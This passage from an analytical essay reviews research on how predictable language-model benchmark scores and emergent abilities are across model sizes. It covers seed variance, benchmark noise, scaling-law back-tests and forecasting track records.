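Zhao, Qin and colleagues later tested Gwern's objection about random seeds directly in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026). A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the model's starting parameters and the order of its data. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. With the same data and settings, performance improved smoothly as the models grew for one seed but jumped for another.

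The jumps hid a more gradual change. Models needed a minimum size to learn the skill at all, but above that size the share of successful runs mostly rose steadily. The typical run succeeded only at a still larger size, so anyone who trained one model of each size would probably have put the threshold too high.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues imitated separate runs by resetting the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models to random values. They continued training the models on mixtures of MMLU questions and news, with 80 seeds per mixture. When MMLU made up 10% of the data, runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model again split into two groups. Some scored close to 0% because they had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, and others scored 25% or more. Every run of the 1.5-billion-parameter model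 scored at about chance or better.

The runs still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the MMLU answers, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the split. The training loss formed a single smooth group across the 80 seeds, which helps explain why it is much easier to predict. Training loss is an average over a lot of text, and the loss on most of that text doesn't depend on whether a run has learned one particular skill, whereas performance on a benchmark task may depend almost entirely on that skill.

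Suppose a successful run scores 80% on a task and a failed run 25%, and the chance of success is 30%, 50% and 70% at three model sizes. Averaged over many runs, the score would rise by 11 points at each step, but with only one run per size, each gain would be −55, 0 or +55 points. Like other noise in the middle score, luck in which runs succeed pushes the correlation between successive gains towards −0.5. It could therefore have hidden a positive relation between true gains in the post's comparison, but it would not by itself produce a correlation of zero. The MMLU experiment is also a poor match for the post, because Gopher's scoring always picked one of the listed choices, so a Gopher model that had not learned the format would have scored at about chance, not 0%.

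In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for what changes inside a model when it acquires an ability. They focused on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that learn which earlier tokens to use in predicting the next one. They studied Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using ten seeds for each size and saved versions from throughout training. One test was continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. Some runs of the smaller models never learned to do it, while all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did. The ability appeared at different times across runs, but earlier on average in larger models.

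Within a run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved version and the next. At the same point, several attention heads switched from spreading their attention almost evenly to following specific patterns, such as attending to the previous token or to the text to be copied. To test whether these patterns caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues inserted them into the version saved just before it. Inserting the patterns of 16 heads gave the earlier version most of the later one's ability, though the rest of the network was unchanged. They found the same with three other simple tasks, including working out which of two people in a sentence should receive something.

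The experiment gives good evidence that some jumps happen inside the model and that their timing is partly random. It doesn't show that the same mechanism explains Gopher's gains in high school psychology. The largest Pythia model in the study is about the size of the smallest Gopher model in the post, and each test used a single short prompt.

Chance can also affect scores without any sudden change in ability. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the variation in benchmark scores is useful for comparing models. They define signal as the largest difference between the scores of any two models trained with similar amounts of computation, divided by the models' average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over the last few saved versions of its training run, divided by their average. Across the last 30 versions of a model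 with 1 billion parameters, the score on ARC Challenge varied by up to 1.7 points, even though training was almost finished. They also trained 20 such models with different starting parameters or data orders, and found that benchmarks with more noise late in a run also varied more between runs.

Noisier benchmarks were harder to predict. Heineman and colleagues used scaling laws fitted to smaller models to predict a 13-billion-parameter model's scores on 30 benchmarks, then compared the errors with the noise in that model's scores. The correlation was 0.65, so noise accounted for about 43% of the variation in prediction error. Other factors also contributed, since four benchmarks, including MMLU as a whole, had similar errors of about 2–3% but different amounts of noise.

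A range of 1.7 points seems small next to 5 points of noise in each score, which would be enough to hide a fairly strong relation between Gopher's gains. But separate runs may differ by more, since saved versions from one run share nearly all their training, and scores on some BIG-bench tasks may be noisier because those tasks have far fewer questions than ARC Challenge. Heineman and colleagues found that averaging scores over several saved versions made predictions more reliable. Replacing accuracy with a measure based on loss often helped too, but a forecaster still has to work out how many questions the model will get right.

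## How well benchmark scores can be predicted from many models

alyssavance compared three models at a time. A year later, the research group Epoch AI tested whether a curve through many more models can predict the scores of larger ones. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) covers 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, and the computation used to train them spans five orders of magnitude.

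### Epoch's back-tests

Laboratories train their models with different proportions of parameters and data, so Epoch first had to put them all on one scale. The method has three steps:

1. Put each model's number of parameters and training tokens into a scaling law to estimate its loss.
2. Convert the loss to "scaled compute", the least computation that could reach the same loss with ideal proportions of parameters and data.
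3. Fit an S-curve to the benchmark scores of the models with less scaled compute, extend it, and compare it with the scores of the models left out of the fit.

Some of the models in the post compare differently on Epoch's scaled compute measure. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a well-proportioned model could match Gopher's loss with about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a quarter of what DeepMind used. Matching Chinchilla's loss would take about 4.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Chinchilla's scaled compute is therefore almost four times Gopher's, although the two models took about the same compute to train.

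Epoch's predictions of average scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-bench tasks, had a mean error of 6 percentage points when made one order of magnitude ahead. They were useful but not precise, since 6 points could be a large part of a gain. Gopher's average score rose by 12.9 points on BIG-bench and 30.5 on MMLU over a fortyfold increase in size. Errors grew as Epoch extrapolated further. Good predictions also required scores that had already begun to improve, because it is hard to tell from weak models' scores when a steep rise will begin. Epoch's method would probably not have predicted Gopher's sudden rise on MMLU.

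Single tasks were harder to predict. Epoch predicted more than half of them with an error below 10%, which was clearly better than chance or guessing each task's past average. But some errors were much larger, particularly on multiple-choice tasks, the only kind in the post's Gopher comparisons.

Epoch AI says that earlier analyses found no predictability because they looked at only a few models, and that a pattern appears with more data points. This is plausible, but Epoch also predicted scores rather than gains, so its result doesn't contradict the near-zero correlations.

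Lukas Finnveden had tried something similar shortly before alyssavance's post. *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022) uses S-curves, based only on GPT-3 models, that relate benchmark scores to loss, and adds PaLM to the graph. PaLM's average score was right on the trend, but it did better than predicted on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and worse on question answering and on completing passages. Finnveden didn't put much weight on the average because counting every benchmark equally was arbitrary. PaLM also benefited from two years of better methods, so a score on the old trend was, if anything, slightly disappointing.

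In his compute-based framework for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett used Epoch's result to argue that claims of inherent unpredictability are overstated. He pointed out that most earlier work had considered model size but not the amount of training data. That is a fair criticism of the post's Chinchilla comparison, but differences in training data can't explain the other Gopher results, because DeepMind trained all the Gopher models on the same number of tokens.

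Barnett also argued that sudden jumps matter less than they seem to. They are most common on narrow tasks that a model can either do or not do, such as continuing a number sequence that follows a hidden rule, whereas scientific reasoning has many levels between incompetence and mastery. Most jobs also require many skills at once, so the economic value of AI should behave more like an average over tasks than like any single task. This is a good reason to expect fairly smooth economic effects, but it is less useful for predicting when models will acquire a particular ability. Barnett limited the claim to general measures of performance over short periods, and acknowledged that nobody had data on how AI was improving at most tasks in the economy.

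### Filling gaps is easier than forecasting

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, reported much more accurate predictions, but mostly for the easier problem of predicting results left out at random. They collected 56,143 BIG-bench results from six families of models and trained a small neural network to predict a score from the model family, the number of parameters, the task and the number of solved examples in the prompt. The network accounted for more than 95% of the variation in the left-out scores, with a typical error of 5 points.

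Scores left out at random are easy to predict, because the network may already have the same model's scores on the same task with one and three solved examples when it has to predict the score with two. Ye and colleagues made the test harder by leaving out all results for certain model families on certain tasks, and $R^2$ fell to 86%. The network still had other families' results on those tasks and the same families' results on other tasks.

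A forecaster has no results from a model that doesn't exist yet. In an appendix, Ye and colleagues simulated this by leaving out all results from the largest model in a family. $R^2$ was 0.70 for the largest GPT-3 model, with a typical error of 13 points, and only 0.15 for the largest PaLM model, with a typical error of 27 points. Adding a tenth of the missing results to the predictor's training data raised $R^2$ to 0.88 and 0.68. Testing a new model on a few tasks therefore helps a lot in predicting its results on the rest, but the tests can only be run after the model is trained, so they can't help in deciding whether to train it.

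Even the 0.70 makes forecasting look easier than it is, because much of the variation in BIG-bench scores comes from some tasks being easier than others. In the test with random gaps, just adding an average effect for the task to one for the model accounted for 71% of the variation.

Gains vary less than scores, so the same prediction error leaves a larger share of their variation unexplained. If a task's current score is known, a 13-point error in predicting its next score is also a 13-point error in predicting its gain. Gopher's second gains had a standard deviation of about 14 points. If the gains of the largest GPT-3 model varied as much, the predictions that accounted for 70% of the variation in its scores would account for only about 15% of the variation in its gains.

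### Recent formulas disagree less than they seem to

Two studies from 2025 give opposite impressions of how regularly scores on single benchmarks improve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) sorted 46 tasks from an earlier study by how their scores changed as loss fell. Only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly enough to lie near a straight line after a simple transformation. On the others, scores fell, changed direction, jumped, varied too much or showed no trend.

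The share of tasks that can be predicted may be higher than 39%, however. Lourie and colleagues counted S-shaped curves as irregular because they are hard to extrapolate, so Epoch's method might still work on some of the other 28 tasks. They also found that the shape of a task's curve can depend on the experiment. Scores on a common-sense test changed direction in one set of models but improved cleanly in another, where the questions had more answer choices. A reading test showed no trend among models with similar losses, but a trend appeared across a wider range of losses.

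Researchers at Apple were more optimistic. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped loss and predicted scores directly from computation:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Here $Q$ is the score, rescaled for multiple-choice tests so that chance level counts as zero, and $C is the training computation. The constants $A$ and $\alpha$ differ by benchmark. Krajewski and colleagues fitted them to training runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. Across twelve benchmarks the mean error was about 2 points, and it ranged from 0.5 points on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

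They had several advantages over Epoch. They trained all the models themselves in the same way, so differences between laboratories couldn't affect the trend, and they predicted less than one order of magnitude ahead. Even loss is harder to predict further ahead. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compares scaling laws that each use 128 runs of small models. The laws agree near the data, but their predictions of loss for very large models vary widely.

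Krajewski and colleagues also fitted the formula only to scores at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. This filter would have excluded the average MMLU scores of the Gopher models with 417 million, 1.4 billion and 7.1 billion parameters, which were all below 30%. The training data also affects whether a benchmark passes the filter. When the researchers trained models only on general web text, scores on mathematics and programming stayed near chance, so there was no trend to fit.

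Suppose an easy task and a hard task both follow the formula exactly, and each model uses ten times as much computation as the one before. At each step, $-\log Q$ shrinks to 57% of its previous value on the easy task and 60% on the hard one.

| Task | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | First gain | Second gain | Third gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | 40% | 59% | 74% | +20 | +19 | +15 |
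| Hard | 1% | 6% | 19% | 37% | +5 | +13 | +18 |

Anyone who knows the formula and has exact scores for the first two models can calculate the scores of the other two. But the hard task gains much less than the easy one at first and more at the end, so ranking the tasks by their early gains would give the wrong order for their gains at the last step.

The hard task also shows why low scores make forecasts unreliable. With a second score of 6%, the formula forecasts 37% for the last model. If a little noise changed that score to 5%, the forecast would fall to 28%, and at 8% it would rise to 47%.

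In November 2026, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, described a way to get useful information from models that score near zero. They make a benchmark easier by showing the model part of a worked solution, or by letting a stronger model influence each word of its answer. Even weak models then solve some of the problems, and their scores rise smoothly as they get more help. An S-curve is fairly accurate for all these scores together if its input is

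$$\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3$$

where $C$ is now the logarithm of computation and $H$ is the amount of help. More help therefore has the same effect as more computation. To forecast how a larger model will do on the original benchmark, one puts in its computation and sets $H$ to zero.

Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, van Adrichem and colleagues forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute. The forecast was within 3 points of the actual score, 25.9%, while an ordinary curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Across several model families, on GSM8K and two harder benchmarks, their method had a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 for ordinary curves. However, they mainly report benchmarks on which some models in a family scored zero and others didn't, and ordinary curves do especially badly in those cases. The method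 also needs worked solutions or a stronger model, which may not exist for problems that nobody can solve yet.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a neural network instead of a fixed formula. They trained it on the histories of many training runs so that it could learn the different ways scores develop. Given the first 20% of a new run, it predicted scores on 66 tasks over the rest of the run with a mean error of 1.99 points. Logistic curves had an error of 3.56 points, even though they were given the run's actual future loss.

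This is an easier problem than the one in the post, because it concerns the same model later in its training, with at most five times as much computation. But it shows that a task's past scores help predict later ones when there are enough of them. A version of the network that used only past scores, without loss information, had an error of 2.11 points on MMLU, compared with 2.02 for the full version.

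### Later generations of models

Laboratories change their methods from one generation of models to the next, so even an accurate curve through last year's models can go out of date. One response is to predict from a model's release date, which reflects both growing computation and better methods. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, back-tested six ways of predicting the best models' scores, using 38 models and six benchmarks. The most accurate method used release date to predict a model's general ability, measured as the single number that best summarizes its scores on other benchmarks, and then used general ability to predict the benchmark score. Its typical error was 8.2 points, compared with 10.5 when the same method started from computation. Predicting the score directly, without general ability, gave errors of 12.5 points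 from release date and 11.9 from computation. Only a few of the 38 models were the best of their time, so small differences between the methods may be due to chance.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also combines many benchmarks into one scale, so a trend can continue after models have mastered some of them. On this scale the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

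In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the relation between computation and scores holds over time. They looked at models after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. For each amount of initial training computation, they estimated a score that only 2% of models exceed. They checked whether this limit still held for models released in the next three months.

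The limit held on four of six benchmarks, where the share of new models scoring below it was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The clearest exception was a set of difficult mathematics problems, where new models kept exceeding the old limit. Between the earliest and latest models in the data, the estimated score that a model with 13 billion parameters could reach on these problems rose from 3% to 94%.

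Zhang and colleagues tested the limits for the four stable benchmarks only on the next period's models, and only within the range of computation already observed. A limit that is stable from one quarter to the next can still change a lot over a few years. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU and one of the four, the estimated limit for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 15% to 52% over the whole study.

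People have also had trouble forecasting AI progress in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. In August 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd, as part of a forecasting panel, predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, would be 32% at the end of 2026. Most forecasts were lower, but the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On a programming benchmark, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and models reached 53% a year early. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026.

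Not every forecast was too low. Todd's predictions for the length of tasks AI can complete and for AI's share of work were roughly on track, and most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth so far. The benchmark errors are also correlated, since faster general progress would raise scores on every benchmark.

One of the two main reasons Todd gives for the misses is thinking about progress in percentage points. Going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, but Todd had treated it more like going from 10% to 12%. Someone who looked only at the hard task's first 5-point gain in the table above would make the same mistake, and fitting a better curve would correct it.

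The other reason is harder to fix. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 Todd couldn't tell whether it would continue at the faster pace or slow to its earlier one. Todd often forecast a pace halfway between them, but progress continued at the faster pace.
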